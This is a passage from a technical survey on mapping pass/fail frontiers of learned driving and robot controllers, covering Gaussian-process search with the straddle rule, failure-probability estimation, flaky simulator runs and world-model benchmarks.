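One run therefore settles the matter for its close neighbours and says almost nothing about a bend 100 metres wider. With many runs, the formulas are

$$\mu(x) = k(x)^{T}K^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^{T}K^{-1}k(x).$$

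Here $y$ lists the scores observed so far, $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tested scenarios, and $k(x)$ holds those between the new scenario $x$ and each tested one. If a controller's score varies between repeated runs, the tester adds the variance of that noise to the diagonal of $K$.

The scores $y$ affect the prediction but not its uncertainty, which depends on the kernel and the test locations. A surprising result therefore doesn't raise the uncertainty anywhere unless the tester refits the kernel.

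### The straddle rule

The next run should go where it will improve the map of passes and failures most. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, proposed the straddle rule, which scores each candidate scenario by

$$\mathrm{straddle}(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - t|,$$

where $t$ is the threshold between passing and failing. For a signed score, $t$ is 0. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. A negative value means that the whole 95% interval lies on one side of the threshold.

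| Candidate | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Straddle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.392 - 0.10 = 0.292 |
| Bend B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.980 - 0.80 = 0.180 |
| Bend C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.098 - 0.05 = 0.048 |

The tester runs bend A. The prediction for bend B is the most uncertain, but the car will probably pass it by a wide margin. Bend C is predicted to lie closest to the frontier, but that prediction is already precise, so a run there would shift the estimated frontier by a few centimetres at most.

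Testing wherever the model is most likely to be wrong about pass or fail also selects A from these three bends, but it can make the search test one spot again and again. For a bend right beside an earlier test, with a prediction of 0.001 and an uncertainty of 0.01, the chance of a wrong verdict is 46%. That is higher than for any of the three bends, so the search would keep testing that spot, although its straddle value is only 0.019.

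Bryan and colleagues compared the rules on invented functions with known borders. Each search picked its next run from a fresh set of random candidates. The table gives the number of runs needed to classify 99% of test points correctly for functions with two parameters and 95% for functions with four.

| Rule for the next run | Two parameters, smooth | Two parameters, with jumps | Four parameters, smooth |
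|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Largest uncertainty | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Most doubtful verdict | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

The straddle rule needs about a sixth as many runs as random sampling on the smooth two-parameter function and a fifth as many on the four-parameter one. It is known to test the edges of the parameter ranges too often, because a scenario at the edge has neighbours on only one side, so its uncertainty stays high.

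### What the guarantees cover

The straddle rule was introduced without a proof. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) gives one for a similar algorithm, LSE. LSE puts an interval around the prediction for each scenario and classifies the scenario as above or below the threshold once the interval lies on one side of it, within a tolerance $\epsilon$. It then tests the unclassified scenario whose interval extends furthest past the threshold on both sides, and stops when every scenario is classified.

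With intervals of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, the interval for bend C runs from -0.048 to 0.148 metres. A tolerance of 5 centimetres is just large enough to classify it as a pass, while bends A and B remain unclassified. If the intervals stay at 1.96 standard deviations and don't carry over from earlier rounds, LSE selects the same scenarios as the straddle rule.

The theorem states that LSE stops after a limited number of runs and that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it sorts every scenario correctly, except for some whose score lies within $\epsilon$ of the threshold. The intervals have to be much wider than 1.96 standard deviations for that. The theorem sets the multiplier at

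$$\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\delta}\right)},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of scenarios to sort and $t$ now counts the runs. For 10,000 scenarios, a $\delta$ of 5% and the hundredth run, it comes to 6.6. The proof therefore covers a search that is far more cautious, and needs far more runs, than one with the usual 95% intervals.

The theorem also assumes that the true scores are a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the tester knows. Nobody knows the right kernel for a driving network. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) weaken this condition. Their method tests where it expects to add the most volume to the region known to lie above the threshold, and they prove that it keeps exploring even if the assumed model is wrong. But the proof only covers the limit of infinitely many runs, so it gives little assurance to a tester with 1,000 runs.

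### A map for a driving planner

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) applies the straddle rule to a learned motion planner in ten traffic situations, such as a car cutting in or a merge from an on-ramp. Each situation has five parameters. The planner passes if it stays at least 1 metre from every other road user.

Their tool, GUARD, does 200 runs where the uncertainty is largest and another 800 chosen by the straddle rule. It uses a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.96 in that rule, which keeps the tests closer to the predicted border. It refits the kernel every 50 runs. At the end it labels a scenario a pass if the model predicts at least a 70% chance of passing, a failure if it predicts at least a 70% chance of failing, and otherwise unknown. By that standard, the 110-metre bend in the earlier example would be a pass and the 200-metre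 bend unknown.

Two older methods were given the same 1,000 runs. A grid over five parameters can then have only four values per parameter, which takes $4^5 = 1{,}024$ runs. Pairwise testing tries every combination of values for any two parameters in at least one run. This allows 30 values per parameter but assumes that no failure requires a combination of three or more parameters.

| Method | Share of the space with a verdict | Share of the failure region found | Predicted passes that are really failures |
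|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 88% | 25% | 19% |
| Pairwise testing | 92% | 24% | 18% |
| GUARD | 94% | 59% | 6% |

GUARD is clearly the best of the three, and 1,000 runs is a modest number, but it still misses 41% of the failure region. It labelled about 30% of the failing scenarios on which it gave a verdict as passes, so roughly a quarter of the whole failure region is labelled "pass" and a sixth "unknown". An engineer would worry most about the failures labelled "pass". A limit stricter than 70% would move some of them to "unknown", but it would also leave more scenarios without a verdict.

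The comparison also favours GUARD in one respect. To make five repetitions of every search feasible, Tu and colleagues ran each situation once on a fine grid, filled the gaps by linear interpolation, and tested all methods on the result. Interpolation smooths out any pocket or jump finer than the grid, and a Gaussian process predicts smooth functions well. GUARD would probably miss more on the simulator itself.

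The model's kernel mattered more than the rule for choosing runs. When Tu and colleagues replaced the straddle rule with three rules that look for the lowest scores, the share of the failure region found fell from 59% to between 49% and 52%. They suggest that the failure regions are so small that even the worst failures lie near the border. But when they switched to a kernel that adds up a separate effect for each parameter, the share dropped to 24% and the wrong passes rose to 21%. That kernel can't represent a car that can handle high speed or a tight bend alone but not both together.

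Unlike pairs, maps of this kind can be used to compare two versions of a planner. Tu and colleagues mapped a second, more aggressive version, which failed on 24.0% of the space, compared with 18.5% for the original. Overlaying the two maps showed where the new version fails and the original passes. In one scenario from that area, the new planner changes lanes into merging traffic and collides.

### Jumps and false confidence

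Learned controllers sometimes switch abruptly from one behaviour to another, for instance from driving past a parked van to stopping behind it. The score then jumps, but a Gaussian process models the jump as a slope. In Bryan and colleagues' tests, the straddle rule needed nine times as many runs on the function with jumps as on the smooth one. It still found the boundary, because further runs between a pass and a failure narrow the gap much as bisection does. A jump therefore mostly increases the number of runs needed, as long as the tester has found both sides of it.

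A pocket of failures between two passes is harder to estimate. Suppose the toy car scores +1.5 at 15 m/s on both the 150-metre and 250-metre bends, but would fail on the 200-metre bend, which nobody has tested. The prediction for that bend depends almost entirely on the kernel's length scale, the 50 in $e^{-d/50}$.

| Length scale | Predicted score at 200 m | Uncertainty | Predicted chance of failure |
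|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.97 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 500 m | 1.49 | 0.32 | about one in a million |

Both models fit the two runs perfectly. A tester who fits the length scale to early runs in which the score changed slowly will get a long length scale. The straddle rule will then never select a run at 200 metres, because its value there is negative.

The opposite mistake makes the map useless rather than dangerous, and it is easier to spot. Tu and colleagues once fixed the length scale at 0.02 for every parameter without first rescaling the parameters. One of their speeds ranges from 20 to 30 m/s, which is 500 length scales, so each run informs the model only about nearly identical speeds. The curvature of the road ranges from -0.002 to 0.002, a fifth of one length scale, so the model treats all curvatures as practically the same. GUARD then gave a verdict on almost none of the space, according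 to their table. (Their text has it predicting a pass everywhere, which doesn't fit.)

Far from any tested point, the model predicts the score the tester assumed at the start. If that score is 0, the chance of a pass there is 50%, which is suitably non-committal. Bryan and colleagues instead assume the average of the observed scores. If most runs passed and the average is +1 with an uncertainty of 0.5, the model gives an untested region a 98% chance of a pass.

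### Maps with many parameters

*Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which looks for borders between performance modes in larger spaces. RAPT sorts runs into these modes by, for example, whether an underwater vehicle completed its mission and whether it stayed safe. If the only modes are pass and fail, the border between them is the frontier. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) gives the details.

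Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long. For large searches, RAPT also has a simpler method. For each candidate scenario, it finds the nearest tested scenarios and multiplies the spread of their scores by their average distance from the candidate. The product is high where the neighbours' scores vary widely and there are few tests nearby, which are the same two considerations as in the straddle rule. After the runs finish, RAPT matches each one with its closest neighbour in another mode and reports the close matches as boundary pairs.

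On a test function with two parameters, the search found the whole border in under 1,000 runs. With a third parameter, it needed more than 10,000 runs to cover 90% of the border, and the other methods in the comparison had covered about half as much by then. When Mullins added up to ten parameters that had no effect, the search's precision, roughly the share of runs that land near a border, dropped by about 90%. He reduced the drop to about 15% by measuring how much each parameter influences the score and shrinking the range of those with little influence.

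The main trial had 18 parameters, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the opening of a transmission window. The vehicle was a simulated submarine with hand-written software, made deliberately imperfect so that it would fail often enough. RAPT and an evenly spread design each got a million runs on a computing cluster, and more than 80% of each method's runs were valid.

A million runs over 18 parameters cover the space about as densely as a grid with two values per parameter, so it's unsurprising that RAPT's runs lay only about 10% closer to a border than evenly spread runs. RAPT's more useful gain was placing at least 50% more samples on the rarer borders. Mullins had no true map to compare with, so nobody knows how many borders both methods missed.

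Individual pairs could still be informative. In one, the two scenarios differ mainly in the transmission window. With a shorter window, the vehicle sets off to transmit earlier, wastes less fuel trying to get past a barrier, and finishes its mission. But it later gets trapped between obstacles and crosses a forbidden zone to get home. An engineer would be unlikely to guess this link between the transmission window and a safety violation from a list of failures.

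Having many parameters makes searching for failures difficult, as well as mapping them. Liang, Cheng and colleagues report in *From Particles to Perils* that evolutionary searches for driving failures in dense traffic often converge on a few kinds of failure and miss the rest. Their method moves a set of starting scenarios towards failures together while keeping the set diverse, which helps to find more failure regions but doesn't measure how large they are.

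### Rules that people can read

Even when a Gaussian process over six parameters is accurate, it is hard to interpret. Engineers often want a simple rule, such as "the car fails above 20 m/s on bends under 100 metres". A decision tree produces such rules. It finds the parameter and cut-off value that best separate the failed runs from the passed ones, splits the runs there, and repeats the process in each group. Each path through the tree is then a rule.

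The rules are rectangles, and failure regions mostly aren't. In the toy plot, the car fails in the large region wherever the sideways acceleration exceeds 4 m/s². These two rules contain only failures:

- speed above 10 m/s and radius below 25 metres
- speed above 20 m/s and radius below 100 metres

Together they cover 53% of that region. Adding two more, with corners at 15 m/s and 56 metres and at 25 m/s and 156 metres, brings the share to 75%. If the tester adds sideways acceleration as an extra column, the tree covers the whole region with a single split. How easy the result is to read therefore depends heavily on whether someone has thought of the right quantity beforehand.

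Trees also tend to miss small regions. If the pocket takes up 0.4% of the plot, about four of 1,000 random runs will land in it. A tree that must keep at least ten runs in each group, a common precaution against fitting noise, can't isolate those four, so the engineer gets rules about sharp bends but none about the defect.

Some failures are caused by invalid or unrealistic test inputs rather than by the controller. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) looked for rules that identify these failures. To get enough labelled examples without running every test, they used surrogate models to predict the outcomes of many inputs. Their failure models were 83% accurate on average over systems from control engineering and networking, significantly better than those from the three alternatives they tried.

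A tester could turn such rules into constraints on the search, so that DeepJanus, for example, never simulates those roads again. But the rules put about one input in six on the wrong side, so the constraints would also hide some real failures. It would be wise to have a person read each rule before adopting it. Jodat and colleagues checked their rules against what experts know about the systems.

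### The probability of failure in use

Maps and rules treat all scenarios as equally important, and so does a measure such as AlphaTest's adaptation volume. Drivers don't meet all scenarios equally often. The operating distribution $p(x)$ describes how often each scenario occurs in real use, and the probability of failure adds up the distribution over the failure region:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int p(x)\,f(x)\,dx,$$

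where $f(x)$ is 1 if the controller fails on $x$ and 0 if it passes. The last column below is invented.

| Part of the toy plot | Share of the plot | Share of real driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bends on which the car fails | 13.6% | 0.1% |
| Pocket of gentle bends | 0.4% | 2% |
| Everything the car passes | 86% | 97.9% |

The car fails on 14% of the plot but on 2.1% of its drives, and the pocket accounts for 95% of those failed drives. Fixing the pocket would hardly change the plot, but the car would fail about twenty times less often.

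The direct way to estimate $P_{\text{fail}}$ is to draw scenarios from the operating distribution and count the failures. This needs no model and works with any number of parameters, but it is slow when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.58%, it takes about 17,000 runs to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Each result is weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the distribution of scenarios in real driving and $q$ is the distribution the tester drew from. Suppose half of 100 runs go to a failure region that makes up 2% of real driving. Each of those runs has a weight of $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$, so 50 failures there contribute $50 \times 0.04 / 100 = 2\%$ to the estimated failure rate, which matches the region's share of real driving.

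But this requires knowing where the dangerous scenarios are before running the tests meant to find them. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) solves this by fitting a Gaussian process to pass/fail results. Each round adds three runs: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted border between passing and failing, and one at a random point in the predicted failure region, drawn according to $p$. The method favours common scenarios when choosing the first two, but less so in later rounds. At the end, the fitted model predicts pass or fail at 250,000 grid points without further simulation, and the estimated failure probability is the share of predicted failures, weighted by $p$.

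They tested the method on three invented two-parameter problems with known answers, and compared it with other ways of choosing 999 runs for the same kind of model. The table gives the relative error of the estimated failure probability.

| Choice of runs | One region, failures very rare | Two square regions | Three rounded regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 5% |
| Even grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
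| Moss and colleagues | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

In the first problem, the model built from the even grid labelled more than 99% of the plot correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 58%. Its mistakes lay along the border between passing and failing, where the common scenarios are concentrated in one small stretch. Mistakes in that stretch cover little area but can change the estimate a lot.

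With 90 runs on the problem with two squares, testing only the predicted border gave an error of 94%, presumably because the search refined the edge of one square and never found the other. All three kinds of run together gave 3.6%. Exploration alone gave 4.4%, and over five repetitions that difference is too small to show that the other two kinds of run help on this problem.

The real application is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The network is one component rather than a whole controller, and it fails when it misses the runway in an image. The two parameters are the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. Moss and colleagues tested 999 simulated images, and the network failed on 571. The same number sampled from the operating distribution would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability of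 0.58% had settled after a little over 400 images. The true probability is unknown, so this application doesn't test the method's accuracy as the invented problems do. The company was using the results to supplement its certification case with the American aviation regulator.

The final step uses a grid of 250,000 points for two parameters. Six parameters at the same resolution would need about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ points, so random sampling of the model would have to replace the grid. For controllers whose result varies from run to run, Moss and colleagues apply the weights to the observed results instead of the model's predictions. On a small navigation problem with a rare failure, about 9% of their runs failed, compared with 0.041% under plain sampling, which needed 100,000 runs to establish the reference value.

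All of these estimates depend on the operating distribution, which is usually the least reliable input. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and they stress that the result depends on this choice. If a detector failed only above 5 degrees, the failure probability under that assumption would be about 3 in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 1 degree it would be 2.3%, about 700 times higher, with the same detector and runs. Recorded flights would give a better curve. The tester can then recompute the probability without new simulations, though the model will be least reliable for angles that were rare under the first curve, because the search tested few of them.

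## Checking a frontier against chance and against other simulators

The two verdicts in a frontier pair may change when the tester reruns the same scenarios, or they may hold in one simulator but not in another. Both problems are common enough that a tester should check a pair before relying on it.

### Identical scenarios with different outcomes

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 traffic scenarios ten times each in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, the self-driving car meets a red car at a four-way stop. In some runs it got through safely, in some it hit the red car, and in others the two cars blocked each other.

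The results varied in 40 of the 128 scenarios (31%). Osikowicz and colleagues had controlled the driving network's randomness, so they attribute the variation to the simulator, where small rounding errors and the order in which parallel processes finish can both change a run. Their count includes any change in the number of infractions, so it includes scenarios that fail every time but with one collision in some runs and two in others. The share of scenarios whose verdict flips must therefore be lower. They found no variation in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator.

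In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) counted changed verdicts directly. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for a fifth, slower setup, and ran every test ten times. Most setups had four requirements: stay in the lane, keep clear of other vehicles, keep clear of fixed objects, and reach the destination. The table gives the lowest and highest share of changed verdicts across the requirements.

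| Simulator and driving system | Minutes per run | Tests whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1.5 | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a conventional controller) | 5.6 | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (a single network) | 12 | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, town with traffic | 2 | 23% to 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty road, lane-keeping only | 1 | 1% |

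Amini and colleagues obtained these figures after making the simulators as repeatable as they could, with fixed random seeds wherever the simulator allowed it. They suggest that Pylot varies less than Transfuser because Pylot's conventional controller corrects some of the noise in the networks' outputs.

The last row, like lane-keeping studies, put one car on an empty road, but its roads were random, and most random roads are nowhere near the frontier. The car's score varied noticeably on about one road in eight, but this changed the verdict on only one in a hundred. If a score varies by 0.2 metres between runs, the verdict can change on any road that scores within 0.2 metres of zero, and a frontier search collects exactly those roads. The share of unstable verdicts in a DeepJanus archive is therefore probably well above 1%.

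Some testers discard flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others without any change to the test. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that between 1% and 5% of its road tests were flaky and removed them from its dataset. Doing the same when mapping a frontier would delete part of it, though it may be sensible when training a model to predict clear outcomes.

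It would also discard real information. Two members of Amini's team watched videos of ten reruns for each of 40 flaky CARLA tests. Only one test contained something physically impossible, a run in which the streets disappeared under the car. In the others, the car behaved differently from run to run. Sometimes it did something odd, such as suddenly turning in circles, but often every run looked normal. In one test, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another.

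*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) separates two sources of variation between runs, randomness in the controller's algorithm and randomness in the infrastructure that runs the test. A robot policy that uses random numbers to choose its movements will also do so on the real robot, so that variation belongs in its results. Variation from process timing in a simulator doesn't occur on a real road, although real roads vary in other ways. A tester can tell the two sources apart by fixing the controller's random numbers and repeating the run, since any variation that remains comes from the infrastructure.

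### A frontier made of success rates

When outcomes vary, a tester can place the frontier where the success rate crosses a chosen level, as Chen and colleagues do with their 50% threshold for recoverability. A tester can also place it where the success rate drops sharply between neighbouring scenarios, as Zhang and colleagues do in WorldFailBench.

These definitions can disagree. Suppose a robot's success rate falls steadily from 95% to 5% as an object moves 40 cm across the table, or 9 points every 4 cm. A 50% threshold puts the frontier in the middle. A rule that requires a 30-point drop between neighbouring test positions finds no frontier if the positions are 4 cm apart, but finds one at every step if they are 16 cm apart, so a tester who reports drops has to report the step size too. A sudden fall from 100% to 70% satisfies the drop rule but never reaches the 50% threshold.

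The right level depends on the use. A 50% level marks where the controller becomes more likely to fail than to succeed, which is useful for finding weaknesses but far too lax for approving a car. Stricter levels take more runs to check. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller succeeds in a scenario at least 99% of the time takes about 300 runs with no failures.

Sometimes the method sets the success rate at the frontier without anyone choosing it. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that runs each test once with one that runs it ten times and keeps the worst score. Under the worst-of-ten rule, a scenario with a true success rate of 93% per run fails about half the time, so the frontier lies near 93%. The second search found many more failures (for example, 888 against 122 for the CARLA autopilot and fixed objects). It also used ten times as many simulations, so the comparison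 doesn't show whether repeating tests is better than trying ten times as many new ones.

### Pairs that exist only by chance

A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, so a rule that selects large differences between estimates will also select some that arose by chance. Suppose a robot succeeds exactly half the time in two neighbouring scenarios, so there is no frontier between them. A tester who runs each scenario ten times and reports any pair whose success rates differ by at least 30 points, or three successes, may still report this one.

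The chance of a false pair follows from tossing a coin 20 times. Count the successes in one scenario and the failures in the other. Each has a probability of one half, so their total behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses, and it differs from 10 by exactly the gap between the two success counts. The gap is two or less when the total lies between 8 and 12:

$$P(\text{gap} \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=8}^{12}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 1 - 0.737 = 0.263$$

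About 26% of such pairs would therefore meet the rule even though their scenarios do not differ. More runs reduce this error quickly and also help the tester find real drops.

| Runs per scenario | Both scenarios truly at 50%: reported as a pair | True drop from 75% to 25%: reported as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 8% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 99% |

The error also depends on the success rate. If both scenarios succeed 90% of the time, ten runs each give a false pair in about 6% of cases, and they never give one if both scenarios always succeed. A scan is therefore fairly safe in scenes that the robot always or never manages, but not in scenes with middling success rates. If the robot had a 50% chance at each of 21 positions, about five of the 20 neighbouring pairs would meet the rule, with an average apparent drop of 37 points.

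The remedy is to run the selected pairs again and judge them only by the new runs. Only about 3.5% of the pairs without a real difference would pass the 30-point rule twice in the same direction. In this example, the scan takes 210 runs and the check about 100 more, while running every position 20 times would take 420 runs and 8% of the pairs without a real difference would still pass. Pooling the old runs with the new ones would bring back part of the error, because a false pair with an apparent drop of 37 points would still show a drop of about 18 after pooling.

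A search that runs each scenario only once is much more likely to be misled by chance. If the car stays in its lane half the time on each of two similar roads, one run on each will give one pass and one failure half the time. DeepJanus would treat that result as a frontier pair. A few reruns of both roads would usually show the mistake, as they would after a bisection.

### The cost of running everything again

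Rerunning every test often takes too long. Amini and colleagues' 10,000 runs with Pylot took 39 days of simulation. For Transfuser, 1,000 tests with ten runs each would have taken 83 days, so they used only 100 tests.

They tried two ways of saving runs in their random search. The simpler one runs each test twice and adds eight more runs only if the two scores differ noticeably. The other uses a small classifier to predict, from the scenario and the first run's score, whether the score would vary between runs. A second classifier determines after each further run whether to continue.

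| Setup | Ten runs for every test | Two runs, then eight more if scores differ | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 10,000 | 5,323 | 4,420 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 10,000 | 7,391 | 3,631 |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 10,000 | 4,153 | 4,396 |

Both methods found worse driving than a search that ran each test once, though not quite as bad as one that ran each test ten times. The classifiers save many runs only with Pylot. Their training data also came from tests run ten times each, so a tester makes up for those runs only by using the classifiers in several later searches.

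A frontier search can save runs more simply if it has a signed score. A car that stays 1.5 metres inside the limit doesn't need a second run if its score usually varies by 0.2 metres between runs. The tester can save reruns for scenarios with scores near zero. A surrogate model fitted to the scores can reduce the reruns further.

### Scans for sudden drops in success

Zhang and colleagues built frontier pairs for robot policies to test world models. A world model is a network trained to generate the next camera images from the robot's actions, so a policy can act in generated video instead of in a simulator or laboratory. If world models were reliable, testers could map frontiers without building a simulated scene for every task. WorldFailBench checks how reliable world models are against two ordinary simulators, RoboTwin (with a two-armed robot) and LIBERO (with a single arm).

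Each scan starts from a scene in which the policy succeeds and changes one property of one object while everything else stays fixed.

| Property | Range of the scan | Step in RoboTwin | Step in LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 40 cm either way | 4 cm | 2 cm |
| Orientation | 120° either way | 20° | 10° |
| Size | 0.4 to 2 times the original | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The policy runs ten times at each step, and two neighbouring steps qualify as a pair if their success rates differ by at least 30 points. For each simulator, Zhang and colleagues selected 20 pairs per property, 60 in all. They froze the list, including which member of each pair had the higher success rate, and ran every member ten more times with new random seeds. They used only the new runs as the reference, and kept every pair even if its difference shrank below 30 points or changed direction.

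This procedure handles the selection error well. Reusing the original runs would have inflated the reference drops, because some pairs were selected partly by luck, and even a perfect world model would have seemed to understate the drops. Keeping the failed pairs on the list also prevents a second round of selection.

Some of the drops are very abrupt. LingBot-VLA-v2, a vision-language-action model, handled a bottle correctly in all ten runs with the bottle turned -60° from its original orientation, and in none of ten runs at -80°. Two scenarios with equal success rates would almost never produce a difference this large.

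### Seven world models on the same pairs

Each world model ran the same policy ten times on both members of every pair. Since a world model has no built-in check for success, two language models judged the videos, and a person settled their disagreements.

Let $\Delta$ be the success rate of the first member of a pair minus that of the second, measured in the simulator ($\Delta_{\text{ref}}$) or in the world model ($\Delta_{\text{wm}}$). For a set $B$ of pairs, order accuracy (OA) is the share of pairs for which the world model gets the direction of the change right, and gap error (GE) is the average error in its size:

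$$\mathrm{OA} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{B}\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta_{\text{ref}}\,\Delta_{\text{wm}} > 0\big], \qquad \mathrm{GE} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{B}\big|\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\Delta_{\text{wm}}\big|$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a world model that predicts no change scores 0 for order. For the bottle, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is 100 points. A2World and GE-Sim each predicted a drop of 20 points, so they got the order right with an error of 80 points. One model predicted no change, an error of 100 points. The other four predicted that turning the bottle would raise the success rate. A tester scanning the bottle's orientation in any of the seven models with the same 30-point rule would have missed this drop.

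As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues also measured the pairs a second time in the simulator itself. The table gives the RoboTwin results, averaged with equal weight on each combination of task, policy and starting scene. Gap errors are in percentage points.

| | Position: order | Position: gap | Orientation: order | Orientation: gap | Size: order | Size: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, measured again | 100% | 0.5 | 95% | 1 | 100% | 2 |
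| A2World | 69% | 52 | 41% | 62 | 46% | 58 |
| BWM | 69% | 53 | 26% | 61 | 36% | 59 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 58% | 59 | 32% | 62 | 39% | 65 |
| Ctrl-World | 61% | 46 | 36% | 72 | 76% | 50 |
| DreamDojo | 60% | 51 | 32% | 68 | 36% | 63 |
| DW05 | 56% | 50 | 31% | 66 | 29% | 64 |
| GE-Sim | 49% | 48 | 59% | 49 | 42% | 59 |

If a world model ignored the change and the policy succeeded half the time in both simulated scenes, ten runs per scene would still give the right order by chance in about 41% of pairs. Six of the seven models are at or below that level for orientation. Most do somewhat better than chance for position, and so does Ctrl-World for size. With 20 pairs per property, differences of 10 percentage points between models mean little.

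A model that compares policies well can still map frontiers poorly. Zhang and colleagues compared five policies on the same tasks, and of the seven models, DW05 had the success rates that agreed best with the simulator's, with an average correlation of 0.60. But DW05 has the lowest order accuracy for size and the second lowest for orientation.

The world models also understated the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), with seven models tested on 60 pairs each. A policy tested in one of them would therefore look less sensitive to its surroundings than it is. This figure sounds worse than it is, because any error counts as an understatement when the real success rate drops from 100% to 0%. The gap errors of 46 to 72 points are better evidence of how bad the predictions are.

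On LIBERO, the six models tested ranked at most 17.5% of pairs correctly for any property, with gap errors of 50 to 58 points. Some predicted failure for almost every scene. In a task of putting a book in a caddy, turning the book from 40° to 50° lowered the policy's success rate from 100% to 70% in the simulator, but DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim predicted 0% for both angles.

The baseline's reported difference of 3.5 points between two measurements looks too small. On LIBERO's position pairs, Ctrl-World and DW05 never got the order right, and both had a gap error of 52.8 points. A model that never gets the order right has a gap error at least as large as the average real drop, so that drop was at most 52.8 points, and many scenes must have succeeded only some of the time. If success falls from 100% to 47% between the two scenes of a pair, two separate measurements of the drop, each with ten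 independent runs per scene, would differ by about 18 points on average. A mixture of very large and moderate drops would lower that figure, but hardly to 3.5 points.

The two batches may have shared some of their random numbers, in which case the baseline understates how much independent runs vary. The conclusion about the world models would still hold, because errors of about 50 points are far larger than the 18 points that chance could explain.

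### Agreement between two simulators

Even a perfectly repeatable simulator may put the frontier in the wrong place. *Two is Better Than One*, by Biagiola, Stocco, Riccio and Tonella, mentions an earlier comparison in which two commercial simulators gave inconsistent safety violations for the same pedestrian-detection system. The paper proposes testing in two simulators, which it calls digital siblings, and trusting the failures on which both agree. A digital twin, by contrast, is a software replica of one specific vehicle and costs far more to build.

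The siblings are BeamNG and Udacity, which use different physics engines. The system under test is a lane-keeping network trained on images from both siblings and from the twin. The method works as follows:

1. DeepHyperion fills its grid of turns and sharpest bends with difficult roads, once in each simulator.
2. Each simulator then runs the roads found in the other one, so both have results for the same roads.
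3. For each cell, the tester computes the share of roads on which the car fails in each simulator, and multiplies the two shares.

In one cell, with roads of three turns, the car never failed in BeamNG but did fail in Udacity, so the product of the two failure rates is 0. The car didn't fail there in the digital twin either. In another cell, with a single sharp turn, it always failed in both simulators and failed on half the roads in the twin.

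The study repeated this for three networks. Each was trained once on plain simulator images and once on images that another network had made to look real. The comparison used more than 10,000 generated roads in total. The table gives the correlation between each failure map and the twin's map, averaged over the three networks.

| Training images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both, multiplied |
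|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator images | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Images made to look real | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The combined map correlates better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases, but its average lead over the better simulator is tiny. The method is more useful as a safeguard for testers who have no digital twin and so don't know which simulator is better, because combining the two avoids the risk of relying on Udacity alone. The correlations are also modest, so the combined map would still misplace a good part of the frontier.

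Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates suits a tester who has little time on a real track and wants few false alarms. If the car fails on half the roads of a cell in each simulator, the product is only 25%, and if it fails in only one simulator, the product is zero. Someone deciding whether to approve the car should instead investigate every region where *either* simulator shows failures. Regions where only one does are also worth keeping because they may point to a fault in a simulator rather than in the car.

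### From the simulated frontier to a physical one

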